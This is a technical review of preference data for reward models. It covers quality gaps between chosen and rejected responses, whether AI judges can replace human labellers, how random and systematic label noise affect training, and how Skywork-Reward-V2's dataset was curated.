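In one of their synthetic experiments, Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected responses but didn't change the true scores, which lay between −1 and 1. They drew rejected responses with probability proportional to exp(α · true score), for values of α from −16 to 16. When α is zero, every response is equally likely. Strongly negative values give "easy" rejected responses with very low scores, and strongly positive values give "hard" ones that are nearly the best available.

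Both extremes lowered connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons constrain scores on the test responses. Accuracy was reliably poor where connectivity was low, but not always good where it was high. That makes sense for a worst-case measure, because some possible scoring functions may be hard to learn from the data even if the true one is not.

The design explains why extreme values of α do badly. To keep the true score unchanged, Pukdee and colleagues had to shift the chosen responses too, drawing them in proportion to exp((α + 1) · true score). At α = −16, a response that scores −0.5 is about 3,000 times as likely to appear on the rejected side as one that scores 0, and about 1,800 times as likely to appear on the chosen side. Nearly every comparison is then between two bad responses, or at the other extreme between two good ones, so almost no comparisons cover the rest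 of the range.

So the experiment supports covering the whole range of quality. It does not test pairs of one excellent and one terrible response. Its accuracy measure also weights all pairs equally, whereas a policy produces more good responses as training proceeds. A test weighted towards good responses might favour the hard condition.

### Policy results: moderate gaps and good responses

The most detailed experiments on the quality gap trained DPO policies. In AIR, He and colleagues grouped response pairs by the difference between their scores from an AI judge on a scale from 0 to 9, then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on 30,000 pairs from each group. Policies trained on gaps of 2 or 3 did best, averaging 1.29 points higher across six benchmarks than those trained on gaps of 1, and 5.42 points higher than those trained on gaps of 4 or more.

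Absolute quality mattered more than the size of the gap. With the distribution of gaps held constant, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. When He and colleagues added their improvements one at a time to a smaller dataset, the moderate gap contributed only 0.45 points, while the higher scores contributed 1.36.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the quality of both the chosen and the rejected response. They sampled 200 responses per prompt from the policy and scored them with ArmoRM. From each set they took seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations (SD) on either side of it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, producing 84 policies, and tested them on AlpacaEval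 2.0.

Training usually worked best on pairs that preferred a response 2 SD above the mean to one 2 SD below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these pairs raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.8% to 48.2%. The usual method of pairing the best and worst of five samples reached 45.2%, and pairing a response 2 SD above the mean with one 1 SD above it reached only 34.6%. No kind of pair made any of the models worse than before training.

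A follow-up with 400 samples per prompt shows how much the rejected response mattered for the same model.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 2 SD above mean | 28.4 | – |

Any rejected response between the mean and 2 SD below it worked reasonably well, but the result in the first row was 11 points lower. If scores are roughly normal, the lowest of 400 is about 3 SD below the mean, so its gap from a chosen response 2 SD above the mean is about 5 SD, up from 4. That increase seems too small to explain the drop. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to outliers, since pairs of the highest and lowest responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best policies. The lowest-scoring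 responses may also be odd, such as being cut off, or ArmoRM may have scored them inaccurately.

"Moderate" means different things in the two studies. A gap of 4 SD is nearly as wide as one model's responses allow, while AIR's best gaps were well short of the maximum on its scale. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* found a third pattern across its 21 datasets, in which policies improved as the average gap grew, then levelled off without getting worse. This is probably partly because it averaged gaps over whole datasets. *Decomposing the Delta* points out that the gap can vary enormously between pairs from the same two generators, so a dataset with a wide average gap can still contain many moderate ones.

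These results are weak evidence about reward models, especially on absolute quality. Pan and colleagues found that raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved DPO policies, even with the quality gap held constant, while the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. Since DPO partly trains a model to imitate the chosen text and reward model training does not, AIR's 9.35 points probably overstate what a reward model would gain from better responses.

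### Errors among the best responses cost the most

There is a separate reason to want good responses in a reward model's training data, and it comes from a theorem by Zhang and colleagues. Give each response a true percentile among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model also assigns scores from 0 to 1, evenly spread, but possibly in the wrong order. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of each response in proportion to exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is

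win rate = ∫₀¹ q(s) · e^(s/β) ds / ( β · (e^(1/β) − 1) ),

where q(s) is the true percentile of the response that gets score s. The exponential weight is what makes the top so important. At β = 0.1, the highest-scoring response counts about 22,000 times as much as the lowest. The theorem also shows that the divergence from the starting policy depends only on β, so reward models with different errors can be compared at the same divergence.

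The formula gives these win rates for a moderate and a weak penalty:

| Errors in the reward model | β = 0.1 (divergence 1.3) | β = 0.01 (divergence 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Worst tenth in reverse order | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Best half in reverse order | 59.5% | 51.0% |
| All but the best tenth in reverse order | 64.2% | 99.0% |
| All but the best 40% in reverse order | 89.3% | 99.0% |
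| Worst 1% scored above everything else | 81.5% | 36.8% |

Reversing the worst tenth makes no visible difference, but reversing the best half leaves the policy barely better than it started when the penalty is weak. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that ranking only the top tenth correctly brings the win rate close to the optimum at moderate divergence. The fifth row is consistent with this, although the top tenth is not enough at a divergence of 1.3. Ranking the top 40% correctly is nearly optimal at both divergences.

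The last row, a case they did not plot, shows a limit to this lesson. Errors in ranking bad responses do little harm only while those responses stay at the bottom. If a reward model gives even 1% of them the highest scores, a policy trained under a weak penalty will learn to produce them and end up worse than it began.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that a response's score depends only on its true quality. Two equally good answers would then always get the same score, regardless of length or formatting. Real reward models routinely violate that assumption. The theorem also covers only a reward model's errors, not which training pairs would prevent them.

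Zhang and colleagues refined each rubric with a pair of responses from either Gemini 2.5 Pro or the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Rubrics refined with the Pro pair were more accurate on pairs of good responses (45.8% against 42.2%, with ties counted as errors) and slightly less accurate on pairs of weak ones (66.7% against 67.9%). Policies trained with the Pro pair's rubrics also did better, by 4.1 points on medical prompts. The accuracy differences are small, but they are in the direction the theorem would suggest.

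It seems sensible for most of a reward model's training comparisons to be between good responses that differ noticeably, with some between good and poor responses so that the model still ranks the poor ones lowest. Excellent and merely good responses are often close in quality, and a single label is least reliable for such pairs, so they need the best judges or several labels each.

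## Can AI judges replace human labellers?

Pairs of good responses that are close in quality need the most careful labels, and careful human labels are slow and expensive. Language models now label much of the public preference data instead. How well this works depends on how often the AI judge is wrong and on whether its mistakes follow a pattern, because a reward model can average out random mistakes but learns systematic ones.

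### How an AI label is made

A typical judging prompt explains what makes a response good, shows the user's request and the two responses, and asks which response is better. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) took the label from the probabilities the judge assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first raised its agreement with human labels on summaries by about one percentage point.

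An AI judge's preference can depend on the order in which it sees the two responses. When Lee and colleagues swapped the responses, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 picked the same position again in 18% of pairs, and the smallest version did so in 56%. They ran the judge in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge prefers response A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. The curation pipeline for Skywork-Reward-V2 randomizes the order instead, which requires half as many judgements. Individual labels may still be wrong, but position no longer favours either response on average.

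A label of 0.6 is a soft label, whereas a hard label would simply mark A as chosen. With p as the soft label and d as the difference between the two scores, the loss becomes

−[ p · log σ(d) + (1 − p) · log σ(−d) ].

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = p, so for a label of p = 0.6 the best score gap d is about 0.41. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even if the judge was nearly undecided.

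Developers can also combine several judgments. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues sampled several judgments from each of a group of strong models, reduced them to one per model, and then combined those across models. But Lee and colleagues found that averaging over several sampled explanations from one judge made its labels agree less with human labels.

Some judges score each response separately. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives each response 1 to 5 points for each of truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared separate scoring with direct comparison for ten judges, and separate scoring agreed better with human labels every time. For GPT-4, the gain was only 0.1 points on helpfulness but 23 on harmlessness. Part of the advantage comes from how they measured agreement, because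 they tested direct comparison with the responses in both orders and averaged the accuracies, so a judge that always picked the first response would get 50%.

A developer can also choose the preference label before the second response is written. In Shen, Xu and colleagues' *RMBoost* (2024), a language model writes one response and then a deliberately better or worse version of it. This reduces labelling errors, but the rewritten responses may differ from what a policy would write. A reward model trained on these pairs also won't necessarily give comparable scores to responses from different pairs.

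### From Constitutional AI to reasoning judges

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An AI judge compared responses for harmlessness using a written list of principles, the "constitution", while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. The resulting policy did better than one trained only on example answers, but Lee and colleagues point out that the study did not directly compare human and AI labels.

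Lee and colleagues made that comparison by training pairs of reward models on the same responses, one with the original human labels and one with labels from the largest PaLM 2. They then trained a small PaLM 2 policy against each reward model, and human evaluators judged the policies. In the table, the policy results for the first two tasks are win rates against the starting policy. For harmless dialogue, they are the share of responses that evaluators considered harmless.

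| Task | Reward model accuracy: human labels | Reward model accuracy: AI labels | Policy result: human labels | Policy result: AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The policies were about equally good on the first two tasks, and AI labels did better on the third. But on every task, the reward models trained on AI labels agreed less with held-out human preferences than those trained on human labels, by as much as 8.2 points. This test favours human labels, because the held-out preferences come from the same annotators and instructions as the human training labels. The PPO experiments with RewardBench 2 showed that reward models of quite different accuracy can train similar policies, so these policy results are weak evidence that AI labels would produce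 an equally good reward model for best-of-N sampling or for a new policy.

Lee and colleagues also tried having a judge score the policy's responses directly during training, without a reward model. For summarization, with the small PaLM 2 as the judge, evaluators preferred this policy 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge's labels. A reward model apparently loses some of the judge's information when it learns to imitate the judge, but the direct method may also have done better because the judge scored the policy's current responses.

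Judges have improved a great deal since then, especially on questions with right answers. Among models that are now old, GPT-4o scores 59.8% on JudgeBench and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scores 86.2%. The gain is much larger on coding, where o3-mini reaches 100%, than on general knowledge, where it reaches 67.5%.

Judging procedures have also become more elaborate. In *RightDiff*, from November 2026, a large Qwen3.5 model listed the differences between two responses, wrote criteria without seeing the responses, applied each criterion and then reached a verdict. The researchers discarded cases in which the verdict contradicted the dataset's existing label or the model misquoted a response. The judge therefore supplied reasons for existing labels rather than replacing them.

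### Why shared mistakes do more damage

Suppose people prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time, and careless clicks then flip a fifth of the labels at random. The better answer wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the fitted score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. The order stays correct, and the reward model will learn it with enough comparisons.

Suppose a judge assesses quality well but adds a bonus of 1 to the longer answer. If the shorter answer is better by 0.5, the judge prefers the longer one 62% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns the bonus as part of quality, and more labels from the same judge make it more likely to rank the longer, worse answer higher.

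*JABER* (2026) lists several biases in AI judges: preferences for their own writing, for certain response lengths and for certain positions. It also notes that judges from the same model family, or with the same prompts and criteria, tend to make similar errors. Developers can correct for position bias by swapping the order of the responses, because they know which came first. No comparable method separates a judge's preference for long answers from the real advantages of a thorough one.

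Adding judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) adapts a formula from survey statistics. If any two of k judges have errors with correlation ρ, their combined votes carry about as much information as

effective votes = k / ( 1 + (k − 1) · ρ )

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is two, which happens to be the figure in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). A hundred judges with the same correlation would still count as fewer than 2.3. If all of them overrate long answers, their agreement makes the label look more reliable than it is.

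Human labellers' mistakes are usually more scattered than an AI judge's, because a large dataset draws on many people with different habits. But people also share biases. The human evaluators in Lee and colleagues' study apparently favoured longer summaries, since adjusting for length reduced the win rate of the policy trained on AI labels from 71% to 59%.

### Skywork's annotation experiments

Liu and colleagues compared AI and human curation by the average benchmark score of the resulting reward model. They started with a verified seed dataset and added unverified public preference pairs. A group of AI judges filtered these pairs in one condition, and human annotators filtered them in another. In a third, the AI judges' prompts also included similar pairs that people had already labelled.

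Plain AI curation raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the seed reward model. Showing the AI judges human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over plain AI labelling. These gains can't be added together because they have different baselines, but human curation clearly helped most, followed by AI labelling with human examples and then plain AI labelling.

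The human-labelled examples probably helped because they resembled the pair in question. The pipeline picks them by comparing numerical representations of the conversation and of the qualities a good answer should have. Lee and colleagues instead put the same few hand-picked examples into every prompt. On summaries, eight examples lowered the judge's agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%. Differences between the models may also explain why examples helped in one case and hurt in the other.

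In a second experiment, the same human annotators labelled three similar subsets of the data, with different resources available for each.

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain over seed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

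Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from people who judged the bare text without help may be noise, and they were not clearly better than AI judges. Most of the benefit came from the full protocol, which required labellers to look up factual claims and run code to check whether it worked.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, a language model wrote the task descriptions and guidelines, and annotators could consult strong AI assistants as long as they made the final decision themselves. "Human against AI" is therefore a misleading description of the comparison. Liu and colleagues did not test AI judges with the search engine and code tools that the annotators had. Such judges might close much of the gap, particularly on factual questions, and systems like Skill-RM already use tools to check claims. Liu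 and colleagues also suggest that plain AI labels may have done poorly because the judges were not capable enough. The experiments cover only the first of eight rounds of curation.

### Human votes against Gemini's labels

In a more recent comparison with a newer judge, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) took about 155,000 votes from visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to choose between the same responses to the same prompts. Its choice matched the visitor's vote 68% of the time.

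They trained small reward models on 45,000 pairs with human labels, on 110,000 different pairs with Gemini labels, and on both sets together. The Gemini set was larger because AI labels are much cheaper. With every pair weighted equally, the human labels gave the lowest loss on held-out human votes about expert-level prompts. The Gemini labels did poorly despite being more numerous. The combined set did better than the Gemini labels alone but no better than the human labels alone.

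Gemini's 68% agreement with Arena's visitors does not by itself explain this result, because visitors also disagree with one another. If each visitor sided with the majority 80% of the time, two visitors would agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), the same rate as Gemini and a visitor. If Gemini's disagreements were as random as a second visitor's, 110,000 of its labels should have been more useful than 45,000 human ones. One would expect this result if Gemini differs systematically from Arena's visitors.

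Using loss as the measure may also have exaggerated the difference, because loss penalizes overconfidence as well as wrong rankings. Suppose visitors split 70 to 30 on a pair. A reward model that predicts exactly 70% has an average loss of 0.61. One that has learned from a very consistent judge may predict 95%, which gives a loss of 0.93. That is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50%, even though the model ranks the pair correctly. Soft labels might have reduced this problem. Accuracy would have shown how much of the gap came from wrong rankings, but Driss and colleagues describe this comparison only in terms of loss.

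The test set also came from the same site as the human training labels. A test on questions with known answers could have favoured Gemini. The reward models had only half a billion parameters, and the expert test set had 547 pairs.

Adding AI labels to human ones did not help in Lee and colleagues' study either. The policy trained on both won 71% of comparisons with the starting policy, against 74% for the one trained on human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. In Driss and colleagues' combined set, Gemini had labelled 71% of the pairs, so the fitted scores mostly followed Gemini's labels where they differed from the visitors'. The combined set did outperform the human labels when Driss and colleagues applied their main contribution, a method that learns how much weight to give each pair.

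### Where AI labels make sense

Cost is the strongest argument for AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, GPT-4 could label a pair of summaries for six US cents, including a second run with the order swapped, and that human labels cost more than ten times as much. The same budget can therefore cover far more prompts and kinds of response with AI labels, although extra labels cannot correct a bias that all of them share.

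An AI judge also applies the same instructions to every pair, and a developer who finds a fault in them can relabel the whole dataset overnight. Human guidelines are harder to change after thousands of annotators have learned them. However, consistent labels aren't necessarily accurate, and even the largest PaLM 2 model often changed its choice when only the order of the responses changed.

The case for AI judges is strongest when a task has an answer they can check. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of paths through a grid by how often each path visited a goal square. Several open Qwen2.5 models did badly because they miscounted. GPT-4.1 got all 100 test pairs right, so paying people to label such pairs would make little sense. In a sample response, it counted the visits by running a short Python program.

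### What a careful human-labelled dataset looks like

Good human labels take a lot of work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, describes 40,476 pairs labelled by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. They could search the internet but could not use language models.

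Three to five people judged which response in each pair was better and by how much, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. Agreement among the remaining judgements was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This overstates how much the annotators originally agreed, because the outliers had already been removed.

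They then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different datasets.

| Training data | Labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English subsets | Human | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual subset | Human | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Human | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | Human and AI | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork's 80,000 pairs | Human and AI | 73.6 | 64.9 |

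The datasets with only human labels did best on both benchmarks. They also differ from the mixed ones in prompts and generators, so the labels may not be the cause.

The same experiments show that human labels can teach a reward model systematic preferences. Wang and colleagues had asked code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those pairs scored 94.0% on RM-Bench when the correct response also had the more elaborate style, and 52.2% when the wrong one did. The English and multilingual subsets came from different annotation companies. When a short correct answer was paired with a long wrong one instead of a short wrong one, accuracy fell by 24.8 points for the reward model trained on the English subset and by 6.4 points for the one trained on the multilingual subset. The companies' training of annotators may have contributed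 to this difference, though the prompts differed too.

### Which pairs to send to people

If human labels are worth more but cost ten times as much, a developer can reserve them for cases an AI judge is likely to get wrong. Disagreement between AI judges is one sign of such a case. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, had three AI judges compare candidate corrections and asked four people to check 100 of the pairs. Among pairs where the people reached a consensus, their choice matched the AI label 77.4% of the time when the AI judges had been unanimous and 57.9% of the time when they had split.

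These percentages come from at most 50 pairs each, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Split votes look like good candidates for human review. But the unanimous judges still contradicted the human consensus in more than a fifth of cases, and developers who send only split votes to people would miss those errors. They should therefore also send a random sample of the unanimous pairs.

Skywork's pipeline uses human labels to find the reward model's weak spots. After each round of training, it tests the model on pairs that people have labelled. For every pair the model gets wrong, the pipeline retrieves eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For a pair the model gets right with predicted probability p, the pipeline retrieves 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, so it retrieves two when p is 0.8. AI judges then label the retrieved pairs using prompts that include human-labelled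 examples, so one human label can influence many AI labels.

The later, fully automatic stage is riskier. A pair skips the AI judges if the reward model agrees with its existing label. When the model and the label both favour the longer answer for the same bad reason, this check can't detect the mistake. A second check, with a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, gives some protection.

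*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains policies on preference labels from a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. On HH-RLHF, a DPO policy trained with these labels did worse than one trained on the 50,000 original labels but clearly better than one trained on random labels. With IPO, another training method, the policy trained on the classifier's labels did better than the one trained on the originals. The study did not train reward models on the classifier's labels.

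Ordinary users provide labels more cheaply than hired annotators and may know more about their own questions, but nobody supervises their work. *Users as Annotators* (2025) tracks each user's choices over time, estimates who is paying attention, and keeps only those users' labels.

Human labelling mistakes also affect estimates of an AI judge's accuracy. If a judge and a human annotator are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they agree on only 82% of pairs, so the judge looks less accurate than it is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the human error rate is known. The correction assumes that the two err independently given the right answer. If both overrate long answers, they agree more often, and the judge may look more accurate than it is.

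### When AI judges also run the test

A developer who uses an AI judge to test a reward model trained on AI labels may only be measuring how well the model copied AI preferences, as may have happened with GPT-4.1 in *Chasing the Tail*. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 decided which response was correct for some of the hard chat questions in the first RewardBench, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. RewardBench 2 only reduces this problem, because two AI judges decided which responses in its Factuality domain were accurate.

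Results for policies can have the same problem. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He and colleagues trained summarization policies on scores from AI judges, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the best policy's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time. Without human evaluators, we cannot tell how many of those wins reflect better summaries rather than preferences that AI judges share.

Even when reward models are trained on human labels, a language model judge can bias their evaluation. Wang and colleagues trained policies with their English and multilingual reward models and used GPT-4 Turbo to grade the results on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The policy trained with the English model scored 9.24 and the one trained with the multilingual model scored 8.81, although the multilingual reward model relies less on length and does better on RM-Bench. The multilingual model may be worse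 for training policies, or GPT-4 Turbo may give higher scores to the longer, more heavily formatted responses that the English model rewards.

Tests that contain only AI-written responses can also miss a preference for AI writing. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories. The models did much worse when a person had written the better story and a language model had written the other than when language models had written both. Training on AI labels is one possible cause, but the study did not isolate it.

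Questions with known answers avoid the circularity, but people have to do at least some of the judging of a story or a condolence letter. Even a small human check can be useful. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* compared human and AI verdicts on six contests between policies, and the two agreed on the winner in all six. Repeating the whole evaluation with people would have taken about 20,000 judgements.

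## Is a small clean dataset better than a large noisy one?

A developer who cannot afford to have a person check every preference pair has to choose between a small set of carefully checked pairs and a large set of doubtful ones. The right choice depends mostly on whether the mistakes in the large set are random or systematic. More labels can make up for random mistakes, and it is easy to estimate how many are needed, but they cannot make up for systematic ones.

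### The cost of random mistakes

The earlier example of careless clicks follows a general rule. If people prefer the better of two answers with probability p and random mistakes flip a share e of the labels, the better answer wins with probability

½ + (1 − 2e) · (p − ½).

If each label is flipped with probability e, the better answer is still preferred more often on average as long as e is below one half, but its lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Chance error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so estimating this smaller lead with the same relative precision takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

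| Labels flipped | Remaining share of the lead | Labels needed | Clean labels that a million noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many | 640,000 |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times | 250,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 40,000 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times | 10,000 |

The argument goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), which studied yes-or-no labels. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, a rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with the noisy labels more often than the correct rule does, by d · (1 − 2e), so enough examples will reveal that it is wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys later work and emphasizes that random flips preserve the ranking of candidate rules by expected error. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound that depends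 on e in the same way, for policies trained with a version of DPO that corrects for flips.

By the same formula, if a perfect label costs ten times as much as a noisy one, noisy labels are better value as long as fewer than about 34% of them are wrong. Error rates in real datasets may not be far below that. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of comparisons in HH-RLHF. If every pair had a right answer and both sides erred independently at the same rate, each would be wrong about 25% of the time. Some of the disagreement surely reflects differences in taste, so this is a rough estimate.

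Filtering can help even when it discards many correctly labeled pairs. For example, a filter might remove 400,000 pairs from a dataset of a million, reducing the share of flipped labels from 25% to 10%. More than half of the discarded labels would be correct, but the filtered dataset would be equivalent to 384,000 clean labels, up from 250,000.

### Mistakes that more data cannot remove

Suppose that 10,000 clean pairs let a reward model estimate the value of some feature, such as a cited source, with a typical error of 0.1. A million pairs with 25% of the labels flipped at random would reduce the error to 0.02. But if the million labels share a bias that raises the estimate by 0.2, the error would stay at about 0.2, which is no better than with 2,500 clean pairs.

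Driss and colleagues construct a linear regression problem in which a large source dataset has slightly wrong labels in one half of the input space. They prove that training on the source and then fine-tuning on a few correct examples leaves an error that remains however large the source becomes. Using the correct examples to select which source data to train on removes that error.

A software bug can introduce systematic errors across a large dataset. Wu reports that UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used preference datasets, had a scoring bug that someone found by manual inspection months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

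Annotators are also poor at catching wrong labels. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and said it was their choice. They noticed only 9% of the swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. Asking annotators to explain their labels is therefore a weak safeguard against errors in recording them.

An average error rate can mislead because mistakes are more common in some kinds of pairs than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in common preference datasets and finds it in both human-labelled and AI-labelled sets, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

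Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF to test how much it matters which labels are wrong. The reward model kept most of what it had learned when the reversed pairs had the widest score gaps, but lost nearly all of it when they had the narrowest. In the smaller of two reward models, reversing the narrowest-gap pairs changed the model's preference on 40% of comparisons, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random (44%).

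This result is surprising because a wrong label on a near tie should matter little. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. The evidence comes from two small models and one dataset, so the result needs to be replicated. But it suggests that a dataset with 30% wrong labels can be much worse than the table above implies if all the errors fall on one kind of pair.

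### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose

Judged by accuracy alone, reward models appear to tolerate random label flips well. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

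Those percentages overstate how much performance is retained, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that drops from 70% to 63% accuracy keeps 90% of its score but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

The damage from flipped labels is easier to see in a reward model's scores than in its accuracy. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards one half, as the Bradley–Terry loss implies. Wu found that the average score gap halved when 16% of labels were randomly flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for one with 2 billion. Yet flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, which few developers would notice.

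Wu also tried best-of-N sampling with up to 64 responses per prompt, judging the selected responses with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%. The reward model trained on the 50% flipped labels still gave its selections higher scores as N grew. Its scores had become more strongly correlated with response length, so training on random labels did not make its preferences random.

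Label noise lowers reward model accuracy more in some subjects than in others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, which should make roughly a quarter of them wrong. The resulting reward model scored 75.7% on the first RewardBench and 62.9% on RM-Bench. Safety scores fell little, while scores on difficult chat and reasoning fell more.

The experiments agree with the theory that random noise mostly slows learning. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, but the predicted scaling trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that the trend takes more comparisons to become clear when labels are noisy.

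### How Skywork cleaned 40 million pairs

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest published attempt to get both size and quality. Liu and colleagues started from their earlier set of 80,000 pairs and a huge pool of public ones, and worked in two stages. The first stage involved people and ran for eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge it.
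2. People check some of the pairs under a strict protocol. Their "gold" labels serve as a test set and as examples for AI judges, whose own "silver" labels become the training set.
3. A reward model trains on the silver labels, and the team keeps the checkpoint that ranks the gold pairs most accurately.
4. The pipeline retrieves unchecked pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes and uncertain cases, and AI judges label them for the next round.

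This stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions automatically. It kept a pair if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on gold labels and also with either the main reward model or the AI judges. This left 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per label. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the final set.

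Their labels made the AI judges much more reliable. Without human guidance, the judges disagreed with the gold labels on 25% of objective pairs and 37% of subjective ones. With guidance and retrieved examples, those figures fell to 7% and 16%. If the errors were random label flips, matching a clean dataset would take 1.4 times as many pairs instead of 4 times for objective preferences, and 2.2 times instead of 15 times for subjective ones. The true benefit could be larger or smaller, because AI judges' mistakes are not random and the gold labels are not perfect.

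### Twelve million pairs that added nothing

Liu and colleagues tested size and quality separately on an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores during the first stage, in which each round added to the data from earlier rounds. "Reversed pairs" are pairs whose labels were judged wrong during curation and which were then added back with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

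| Training data | Seed set | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.5 |

When Liu and colleagues added 12 million more unfiltered pairs, the reward model was no better than the seed model. Curated data kept improving the scores in both stages.

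Random label flips cannot easily explain the failure of those 12 million pairs. Even with 40% of the labels flipped, they would be as informative as 480,000 clean pairs, six times the size of the seed set. Either the labelling errors were systematic, or most of the pairs added nothing to what the reward model had already learned. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but the success of the filtered data favours the first.

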